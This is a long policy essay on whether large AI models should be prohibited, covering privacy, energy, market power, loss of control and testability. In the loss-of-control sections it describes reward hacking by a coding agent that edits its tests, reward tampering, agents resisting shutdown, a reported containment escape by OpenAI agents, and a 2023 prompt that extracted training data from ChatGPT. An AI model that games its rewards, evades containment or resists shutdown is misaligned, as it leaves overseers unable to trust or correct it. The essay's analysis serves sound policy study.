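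In its conclusion, Amnesty also calls for prohibiting standalone systems that "have demonstrated patterns of discrimination", however their developers got the data. In its recommendations to states, it leaves this criterion out of the prohibition and asks them only to stop uses of AI that worsen inequality, so the ban's scope is uncertain. Most large language models would probably show some pattern of discrimination if researchers looked hard enough, so the conclusion's wording could ban far more products than the recommendations would.

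Much also depends on how "unlawful" is defined. Under Amnesty's working test, scraping should count as unlawful when developers are not open about their data sources and have no process for excluding personal data.

Amnesty wrote to ten companies, and five replied. OpenAI said it limits the personal information used in training, for example by excluding sources that gather large amounts of it. It also said it trains its models to refuse requests for private details about people. Meta pointed to its human rights commitments and published policies, and said it did not have time to answer each point. Microsoft, Amazon and Intel mostly described their human rights assessments and environmental plans. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and VMware had not replied when the briefing came out.

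Amnesty did not verify OpenAI's claims and says they do not directly affect its findings. But the proposed ban exempts developers who protect personal data, and OpenAI says it has some protections. ChatGPT would be illegal under Amnesty's definition if those protections were not real or not sufficient. A regulator would have to determine this, and the briefing does not say how much filtering would be enough.

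### Is public web data private?

International human rights bodies reject the argument, often made by developers, that people who post in public have given up their privacy. Amnesty quotes the UN human rights office, which holds that sharing information publicly "does not render its substance unprotected". The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to regulate private companies' databases as well as their own. However, the treaty behind these statements, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds states, while companies' responsibilities fall under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. So the first two steps of Amnesty's argument establish that states must regulate scraping, but not yet that they must ban the products.

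European data protection law applies to companies directly. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, and it took comments until the end of October. The board confirms that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data on open web pages, and that posting there does not mean agreeing to AI training. It also thinks consent is an unrealistic basis for scraping, because a developer has no contact with the millions of people concerned. Private developers usually rely instead on "legitimate interest", which requires them to have a real and lawful interest, to need the personal data to pursue it, and to show that people's rights do not outweigh it.

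The board's examples indicate where the line falls. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model generally can if it does all of the following:

- uses only open pages where people have clearly made the content public themselves
- respects copyright holders' objections
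- limits how much the model memorises and what it will generate
- helps people exercise their rights
- lists its sources publicly

That standard is hard to meet because much of the personal information on the web was posted by someone other than the person it concerns, such as in a court report, a neighbour's complaint or a friend's holiday photograph. A developer who crawls billions of pages can't check who made what public. The rules are stricter for data about health, ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation, which the GDPR prohibits using without a specific exemption. The EDPB suggests that a 2019 court ruling on search engines may help developers who collect such data by accident, provided they try to filter it out and delete what they find, but it wants each case judged separately.

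The EU permits some scraping but not all. The European Data Protection Board says explicitly that the GDPR does not bar training on large volumes of data. EPIC, an American privacy group, has urged the board to be stricter. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticizes the board for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect its own admission that developers may not know what they have collected.

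European governments want to clarify data protection law in AI developers' favour. On 21 October, member states agreed their position on changes to the GDPR and related laws, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would expressly let developers use personal data without consent to build and run AI, on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The outcome is hard to predict, because Agence Europe reported in April that the same governments opposed the clause. The privacy group noyb calls the new text "digital expropriation". The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), welcomes the idea because legal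 uncertainty has held back European developers.

If the clause passes, more scraping will be clearly lawful in the EU. Amnesty could still call it unlawful under international human rights law, but it would then be asking European states to ban products built with methods their own laws allow.

Regulators have stopped some practices without banning any model. Several companies planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. Ireland's Data Protection Commission told them this would breach the GDPR, and announced on 4 December 2026 that they had committed not to do it. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that Britain's regulator has also obtained commitments from the largest developers, and that its expectations broadly match the EU's. Someone will have to check that the companies keep these commitments.

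American law protects public data much less. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping profiles open to anyone probably does not violate the main federal anti-hacking law. California's privacy law does not count much publicly available information as personal information. The best-known American rulings on training data therefore concern copyright. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on authors' lawsuits against AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to the market for their books, but added that training without permission would often be illegal.

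These are trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges. A court in Munich has been stricter. According to Amnesty, the court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models memorised protected works and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. A company can usually resolve a copyright claim by paying the rights holder, but paying a publisher does nothing for the people described in its articles.

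### Necessity and proportionality

Even where scraping is lawful, Amnesty's test requires a legitimate aim. Amnesty's examples are national security and public order, and a company selling chatbot subscriptions serves neither. The EDPB is more lenient and accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest. For general-purpose models, whose eventual uses nobody knows in advance, it says the developer should state what kind of objective it has, such as commercial development or scientific research. Anyone who objects to these models because they lack a definite purpose will find this too broad, since almost every product on sale has a commercial objective.

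The necessity requirement is a bigger problem for Amnesty's argument. An interference is necessary only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. Amnesty says that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping for training data". If this is true and the aim is legitimate, scraping meets the requirement, so the claim that makes a ban on the products seem unavoidable is also the companies' best defence. If it is false, scraping fails the test, but developers can keep their products by changing the method.

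That leaves proportionality, where Amnesty argues by analogy with facial recognition. Companies that identify people from photographs scrape billions of faces without consent, and Amnesty regards this as mass surveillance and therefore never proportionate. Language models also depend on the bulk collection of personal data. If the purpose of collection matters, the two cases differ considerably, because a facial recognition company stores faces to find particular people, while a language model developer mostly wants to learn how language works and has little use for any one person's details.

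In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training set by telling it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that indiscriminate data collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, and that developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model. A right to object is therefore worth little after training. This is a good reason to impose rules before training, and either a ban or a requirement to filter the data would do that.

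The proposed ban would not cover the worst privacy case in Amnesty's briefing, because the training data did not come from the web and the model is not a commercial chatbot. Amnesty cites a 2025 investigation by *+972 Magazine*, *Local Call* and the *Guardian*, which reported that Israeli forces were developing a language model trained on Palestinians' conversations, obtained through mass surveillance. The developers reportedly built their own model because existing ones could not handle spoken Arabic dialects. A model built for one population and one purpose can do far more harm to privacy than a general-purpose one.

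### Large models without unfiltered scraping

Apertus is a useful test of whether Amnesty's argument applies to scale itself. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has the same size and amount of training data as the earlier worked example, so it is far above the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Much of the text came from the web, but the team left out sites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if they did so after the crawl. It also removed identifiers such as email addresses and published its data sources.

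Nobody asked the people in that text for their consent, and a filter that detects email addresses will miss the story of someone's divorce. If Amnesty accepts this degree of protection, a large general-purpose model can be legal. If it insists on consent from everyone, Apertus is illegal, but so is RoBERTa, the far smaller model behind Walmart's survey sorter, because its developers trained it partly on web pages. Under either standard, a model's legality doesn't depend on its size.

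Small models can also be trained on enormous amounts of data. The 600-million-parameter model on the Commission's list was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Apertus. Some small models use only local or industry data, as Amnesty hopes, but a buyer can't tell which ones from the parameter count.

Scale still has some connection with privacy. The EDPB says that scraping more websites increases the interference with privacy, and larger models generally need more text to train well. But the amount of personal data a developer ends up with also depends on filtering. Suppose one developer scrapes ten times as much text as another but filters out 95 per cent of the personal data, while the other filters out none. The first ends up with half as much personal data as the second (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). Filters that good may not exist for ordinary prose, but in this example a limit on size alone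 would restrict the more careful developer.

A stricter rule would allow only text whose owners have licensed it for reuse. In 2025 the Common Pile project collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text and used it to train models with 7 billion parameters. These models roughly matched Meta's models of the same size from 2023. The longer training run covered 2 trillion tokens and used about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below the Commission's threshold. Rich companies could exceed this scale by buying licences to much more text, but a strict data rule might still shrink models considerably without setting a size limit. Licences would settle only the copyright question, because a newspaper that licenses its archive can't give consent for everyone named in it.

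The privacy argument is therefore against a method of collecting data. Amnesty more or less agrees. Likhita Banerji, who heads its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, said in the press release that "these choices are not inevitable". This is a strong argument for filtering, disclosure and an enforceable right to object, and for banning models whose developers refuse to provide them, but it doesn't establish that nobody needs to build large models.

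Discrimination is more closely linked to scale. Amnesty cites a 2023 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who found that hateful content and racist stereotyping increased as image datasets grew. Stereotyping is also common in the products. When Australian researchers asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for pictures of pharmacists, 69.7 per cent of those depicted were men and none had dark skin, although 64 per cent of Australian pharmacists are women. Careful data selection could prevent some of this, but as Bender and her co-authors warned, people can't thoroughly check a dataset of billions of items. Small datasets can be just as skewed, though, and Amnesty's earlier research found discrimination in specialised systems for facial recognition and welfare fraud detection.

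### Electricity and water

In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell ran 88 models on ten kinds of task and found that general-purpose models used far more electricity than specialised ones to do the same job, even after allowing for the number of parameters. Part of the difference comes from having a model write out an answer when it could simply pick a label. Sorting a piece of text into a category took an average of 0.002 watt-hours, while generating text took 0.047 and generating an image took 2.9.

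The models in that study were small by current standards. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. That is roughly 120 times the electricity used to classify a text in the study, though Google also counted cooling and idle machines, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The median also doesn't show how much the most demanding requests use, and an agent that calls a model dozens of times will use much more.

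Training adds to this, and the compute estimates given earlier allow a rough calculation. Suppose a developer uses chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of it. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

or about 350 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, training takes about 490 gigawatt-hours. Some 47,000 average American homes use that much in a year. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $700 million. The table applies the same assumptions to two smaller models. It leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

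| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Electricity | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 megawatt-hours | $4,000 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 gigawatt-hours | $9 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 490 gigawatt-hours | $700 million |

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of global electricity. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. One training run on the scale of Grok 4 would use about 0.12 per cent of the 2024 data-centre total. Answering a billion median Gemini prompts a day for a year would use less than a fifth as much electricity as that run. Neither figure is alarming by itself, but the concern is that consumption will grow as more companies train such models and people use them for video, long reasoning and agents.

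The climate damage depends on how utilities generate the electricity. If each kilowatt-hour causes 400 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, the Grok 4 run emits about 196,000 tonnes, whereas on wind or nuclear power it would emit very little. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would add about $20 million to the cost of the run, less than 3 per cent of the chip rental, and about a thousandth of a cent to the cost of a Gemini prompt. If the damage were five times as great and the tax rose to match, the developer would probably still go ahead.

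If a developer can easily afford to pay for all its climate damage, that damage is a poor reason to prohibit the model. Many governments have no adequate carbon tax, and a supporter of restriction could propose a ban as the second-best option. But a kilowatt-hour used in a data centre does the same damage as one used in an aluminium smelter, and a rule on electricity would cover both.

Amnesty points to a 48 per cent rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2023, which Google attributed to data centres and its supply chain. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so much of the rise must have come from other kinds of computing.

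A carbon tax would not help communities that compete with data centres for water and power. People in Cerrillos, a drought-stricken part of Santiago, Chile, have fought a Google data centre, and people in Querétaro, Mexico, have resisted Amazon's. According to Amnesty, authorities in Arizona approved an 8 per cent increase in electricity production to serve data centres while rejecting plans to bring power to parts of the Navajo Nation, where some homes have none.

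Such harms depend on where companies build and who gets priority, so local rules can address them. Amazon told Amnesty that its Querétaro design cools the machines with air and without a continuing supply of water, although this often takes more electricity. Microsoft said it intended to keep the cost of powering its data centres off residents' bills. Governments could make such promises binding through water permits, building consents and electricity prices. Amnesty recommends compulsory environmental assessments and reporting for data centres rather than a ban.

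Local rules offer limited protection because a poor district may find it hard to refuse a rich company, and if total demand keeps growing, new data centres will still have to be built near someone. Replacing large models with small ones would save energy on each answer, but total energy use would not fall if people used the cheaper models correspondingly more often.

### The cost of entry

Of these harms, market power is the most directly connected to size. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that large models would leave power with a few big technology companies, because hardly anyone else could pay for the computing. It cited an estimate that PaLM, a leading Google model of the time, cost $20 million to train. By the calculation above, the computing for Grok 4 would cost about 35 times as much. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs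 had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

Few organisations can afford to develop the most capable models. A public institute can afford a model like Apertus, but a start-up that wants to compete with the leading developers needs billions from investors, and those investors are often the companies it hopes to challenge. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic. The AI Now Institute pointed out that open-source models don't remove this dependence, because their developers still need other companies' computers.

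The institute's forecast has held up only partly. The leading developers now include Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which it named. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors feared that cheaper models would undercut the American companies, and Amnesty notes that the chip maker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value. A market that one release can affect this much is not closed, but it remains extremely expensive to enter. Falling prices for older models don't help much if customers want the newest ones.

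Scale is also only one source of the big companies' power. Google can collect training data with the crawler it built for its search engine, and Meta has the photographs and posts that people share on its platforms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the cloud services that other businesses use to rent models of every size. If small models replaced large ones, most customers would probably rent them from the same three companies. Competition law can address these advantages directly, for example by stopping a cloud company from favouring its own models. Governments can also buy computing power for universities and small developers, as Switzerland did for Apertus.

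Those remedies would not lower the cost of the largest training runs, but a cap on training compute could. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the most expensive legal run would cost about $14 million on the assumptions above, which hundreds of companies and universities could afford. A licensing system might instead strengthen the largest companies, because those best able to satisfy a regulator already have large legal departments. A plain cap would therefore be a better way to break up market power than a demanding permit.

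## The argument from loss of control

The argument from loss of control is that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended and that people could become unable to stop them. This has not happened, whereas the harms from data collection, energy use and market power are already happening and result from people's choices. On this argument, a model could be too dangerous to build even if its developer paid for all its data and ran on wind power.

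### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre notes that developers train modern AI towards a goal instead of writing out instructions for it, so nobody can reliably predict how it will pursue the goal or explain its behaviour by reading its parameters. This hardly matters for a chess program, but Aguirre thinks it becomes dangerous when a system matches or exceeds the most capable humans in three properties at once: autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many things and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (being good at cognitive tasks).

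The argument concerns systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, because a system that lacks any one of them is easier to control. Without autonomy, it only advises, and a person can ignore the advice. Without generality, it can't act outside its own field, so a superhuman Go program can't stop anyone from switching it off. Without intelligence, its plans fail when people oppose them. A system with all three could act without permission, find methods its designers never thought to block, and succeed against people trying to stop it. Aguirre adds that the same combination makes humans so effective, so machines that had it could replace people wholesale.

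Aguirre accepts that Tool AI, which lacks the full combination, can still be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he contrasts a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous even to a careful owner. He thinks systems with two of the properties will take major effort to manage, and he would restrict the public release of powerful ones because users can strip the safety measures from an open-weight model.

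He would forbid the full combination until developers can guarantee control. By a guarantee he means a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, as engineers already provide for other safety-critical machines. For AI the number would have to be tiny. Suppose each copy of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per year of escaping control, and companies run a million copies. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes within a year is

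1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

In reality, copies of one model share the same flaws. They would tend to fail together, so escapes would be rarer but much larger.

Aguirre hopes mainly that mathematical proof will give people a reason to believe the number. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut them down, and he expected AI to extend this to longer ones. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, but somebody still has to state in mathematics what the system must not do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), says it appears impossible to define the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. Proving that the off switch works is therefore a more realistic aim than proving that the system does no harm.

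### Why a system might resist control

The argument depends on AI systems not reliably doing what people want. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can fail. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes the tests can earn the reward by editing the tests. Or developers may reward the right thing, but the system learns something else that coincided with it during training, and the difference appears only once people are using the system. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might do both even though nobody asked it to.

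An extreme case is reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that scores it. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points by doing its job and would earn 1 point by seizing the mechanism, but gets nothing if people catch it and shut it down. Tampering has the higher expected score only if it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised its score would therefore do its job if it was too weak to succeed that often, but a stronger agent with the same goal would tamper. Developers could learn very little from the weak agent's good behaviour about how the stronger one would act.

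This calculation assumes that the agent maximises its score. Training may instead produce habits that happened to earn points, and researchers don't know which description will fit much stronger systems. There is already some evidence of trouble. Bengio and colleagues report that one developer saw a model make unsuccessful attempts to tamper with its reward. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, though this fell far short of a takeover.

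### Four systems compared

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Only within the game | Very low | Superhuman at Go | Tool |
| Small chatbot | Low | High | Low | Tool |
| Current coding agent | High, within limits the user sets | High | High but uneven | Close to the threshold |
| System that does AI research alone | Very high | Disputable | Equal to human experts in its field | Too dangerous to build |

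Aguirre himself puts small language models and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, among the least problematic systems. The other two verdicts come from applying his definitions to newer cases and could be disputed.

A coding agent given a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, reads and edits the files, runs the program and tries again until the fault is gone. The general model it runs on can also write essays and plan holidays. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, and he thought tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the leading systems of that time. Tools have since passed that level. Agents now work through long jobs with little help, and the best models prove new theorems. Whether they match the most capable humans depends on the choice of tasks. Reason's *Bernie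 Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacks a US Senate bill on similar grounds, arguing that the bill would outlaw current AI because its own sponsors describe existing systems as having the forbidden traits.

Whether a model has Aguirre's properties also depends on the software around it. A model that is a tool in a chat window becomes an agent when a short program repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and returns the result. The properties therefore describe a whole system rather than a set of parameters, which makes them difficult to use in a law about models.

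The research system is harder to classify. One could call it narrow because it works in a single field, in which case it has only two of the properties. But AI research involves programming, mathematics and long-term planning, and the system could build a successor much more general than itself. Aguirre regards AI that matches human AI researchers as a critical threshold, after which progress would probably run away. His scheme handles this case badly because it rates a system by its own abilities, while the main danger lies in what the system might build. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* addresses this danger by proposing to prohibit automated AI research as a "precursor" of superintelligence.

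### Miotti's case for a ban

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), an article in *Time*, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. He had explained his reasoning more fully in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Humans decide when to use even the deadliest existing weapons, he argued, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system, research on control is falling further behind, and even if one laboratory solved the problem, another could still go ahead without the solution. Miotti therefore wants a treaty, with the US first banning superintelligence at home.

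Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws the same contrast with weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). A nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

Competition between laboratories is a good reason to think voluntary caution isn't enough, but it supports any binding rule, including a licence that requires a proven method of control. Miotti must also show that no such method is in sight, and his evidence for that is mostly testimony. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models, but this is more a figure of speech than a measurement.

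Miotti's most alarming example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. According to the head of the US National Security Agency, it broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti does not suggest that Mythos escaped its operators, so the example is better evidence of dangerous ability than of lost control.

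A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's chatbots and specialised models legal, and probably human-level systems too. Aguirre would forbid human-level systems that are also autonomous and general. ControlAI's wider plan is stricter because it would add licensing and require companies to demonstrate, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The group also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

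Browne and more than 800 other public figures signed a call to prohibit superintelligence only until the public consents and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. In a comment published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, one signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, supports rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases but calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". This is the claim that nobody needs to build the models, but Moore applies it to machines that don't yet exist, so he would give up far less than Amnesty or Gebru.

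### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to build AI that is highly intelligent but has no agency. In their proposed design, Scientist AI, a world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to please or imitate people, since a system that imitates people may also reproduce their dishonesty and instinct for self-preservation. A biologist could ask how likely it is that a certain protein causes a disease and which experiment would best settle the question, and would then decide whether to run the experiment.

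Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. If people trust its forecast that a candidate will lose an election, the candidate may lose votes as a result. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as though it did not exist or could not affect the world. They also expect the design to become safer with more compute, because its training problem has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to it. They cite experiments suggesting that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

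If companies build agents anyway, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate fell below an agreed limit. The proposal also allows limited agents that know only one field, can take few kinds of action or plan only a short way ahead. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't establish that tools would be good enough to make agents unnecessary.

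### Commercial pressure to build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that AI tools will be turned into agents. Part of the argument is economic, since a person who must approve every step slows the work down. If a task takes 200 steps of five seconds each, an agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends a minute checking each step, the same task takes 3.6 hours, and the customer must also pay for the person. A company that sells the supervised version will lose business to one that sells the agent.

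Branwen also argues that an agent that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem will improve faster than a system that learns only from what people give it. If so, a rule that limits a system's autonomy will also limit its intelligence.

The forecast has been accurate so far. Bengio and colleagues say the leading companies are focused on building generalist agents, and Miotti complains that the companies are taking humans out of AI development.

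Aguirre can accept the economic argument. If competition pushes every company towards agents, companies will not stop voluntarily, and that is a reason for a law. He would also make developers liable for the harm such systems cause, which would reduce the profit from building them. But the economic argument weakens his version of premise 1. He writes that without human-level general AI "we may lose surprisingly little", and the more agents outperform tools, the less likely that is to be true.

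The short program that turns a chatbot into an agent is a harder problem for him. Any tool that can identify which action would best achieve a goal, including Scientist AI, can become an agent if somebody connects it to software that carries out the action. A ban on selling agents would therefore also have to cover agents that customers build from tools.

### How likely is a takeover?

Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried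 to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

He gave shorter-term figures on a podcast a week later, speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps a third unless the industry slows down.

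These figures are roughly consistent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 per cent chance of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year imply about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would take over if it arrived in that time. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year adds up to 27 per cent over three years (1 − 0.9³), well below 50 per cent. But Christiano thinks much of the risk comes later, and that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions.

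Christiano's views are still one expert's judgements. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and admits that few people share this view. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will themselves find a solution in time.

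The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known sceptics. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that AI will spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies, and that people will remain in control of it. They favour preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse, and warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to six of their claims, including that progress in AI has strict speed limits and that people can control advanced AI without first making its goals match their own.

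Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their view is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of takeover, just as a homeowner can expect no fire this year and still buy insurance. They disagree with Christiano about policy, where the size of the chance matters because a 10 per cent risk justifies a hundred times as much sacrifice as a 0.1 per cent risk of the same catastrophe.

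Recent events have helped Christiano's case more than Narayanan and Kapoor's. He cites hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, which are hard to reconcile with strict speed limits, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence of how fast hospitals or courts will hand decisions to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers won over by a disappointing model that they might have misunderstood the thesis, and by the same standard an impressive model does not refute it.

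Surveys of researchers don't settle the matter. The AI Now Institute cites one from 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. Bengio and colleagues cite another in which many machine learning researchers put the probability that building superintelligence would end in catastrophe above 10 per cent. Both groups could be right, because superintelligence could be dangerous even if current methods can't produce it. The 2025 survey also came before the 2026 results in mathematics.

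### Whether the warnings help the companies

Some critics of the AI industry think talk of an AI takeover benefits the companies. The AI Now Institute argues that fears of extinction portray flawed products as all-powerful, which attracts customers and investors and encourages governments to treat AI as an arms race. It also objects that the debate narrows to whether to speed up or slow down, and that talk of human-level general AI makes it harder for other people to be heard, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, Gebru and her co-authors on the 2021 paper objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

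Remarks by President Trump have given the critics some support. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he proposed at the United Nations to rename AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it wins. Sinha argues that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both distort regulation. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

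A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI executives may have selfish reasons for calling for a slowdown, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Also, not all the warnings come from people who stand to profit. Bengio is an academic, and the kind of ban Miotti wants would stop the leading companies from building what they say they are trying to build.

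The objection is stronger as a point about legislators' limited time, since time spent on superintelligence leaves less for welfare algorithms or data centres. The AI Now Institute doesn't estimate how large this effect is, and alarm about takeover may have the opposite effect if it makes voters more willing to regulate AI in general. Like the critics, Aguirre rejects the idea that human-level general AI is inevitable.

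### Large tools and small agents

The argument from loss of control applies to different models than the arguments about data and energy do. A version of Scientist AI trained on most of the public web, with more compute than any model so far, would take no actions, and Bengio and colleagues would expect the extra compute to make it safer. Amnesty would still object to the scraping, and Gebru to the size. A small agent trained only on licensed text would use little electricity, but if it could break into computer networks, copy itself and earn money without supervision, it would be much closer to what Aguirre and Miotti fear. Small models can't do all this today, but they have been catching up with older large ones within a few years, and Miotti worries that superintelligence may eventually need few enough resources to escape monitoring.

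Aguirre's compute cap doesn't exactly follow the distinction between tools and agents. A tool above the cap would be illegal, while an agent below it would be legal unless another rule prohibited it.

Despite these differences, the two camps could support the same bill. A ban on superintelligence would remove one reason for building the largest data centres, so people who oppose data centres may welcome it whether or not they expect a takeover. According to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders has sided with those who fear a takeover, and he also shares the opposition to data centres of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Bannon has also called for a ban on superintelligence.

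Such an alliance would come under strain once legislators proposed exemptions. Aguirre could in principle accept one for very large models that never act on their own, but Gebru could not. Amnesty might accept an exemption for efficient agents trained on licensed text from which developers had removed personal data, while Miotti would want to know what the agents could do. The camps would also disagree about when to lift the ban, because proof that people could control superintelligence would remove Aguirre and Miotti's main reason for it without easing the water shortage in Cerrillos.

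## Can general models be tested and kept within limits?

Premise 3 is that guardrails cannot reduce the harms enough, which means that g, the share of harm they remove, is small. Some critics argue that this is true of any general-purpose model, because nobody can test a product properly without knowing what it is for, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose.

### A product with no intended use

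Engineers test a product against its intended use. The designer of a lift knows how many people it will carry, so an inspector can load it with their weight plus a safety margin and check that the brakes hold. AI developers used to work in the same way, building and testing each model for one specialised task, as Grill (2024) recalls in *Constructing Capabilities*, but ChatGPT had no such task.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2024 that systems promoted as able to do everything are "unscoped and thus unsafe", because nobody can design tests to determine what people should and should not use them for, according to Jaiswal's summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Most of the paper traces the ambition to build human-level general AI back to the eugenics movement, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

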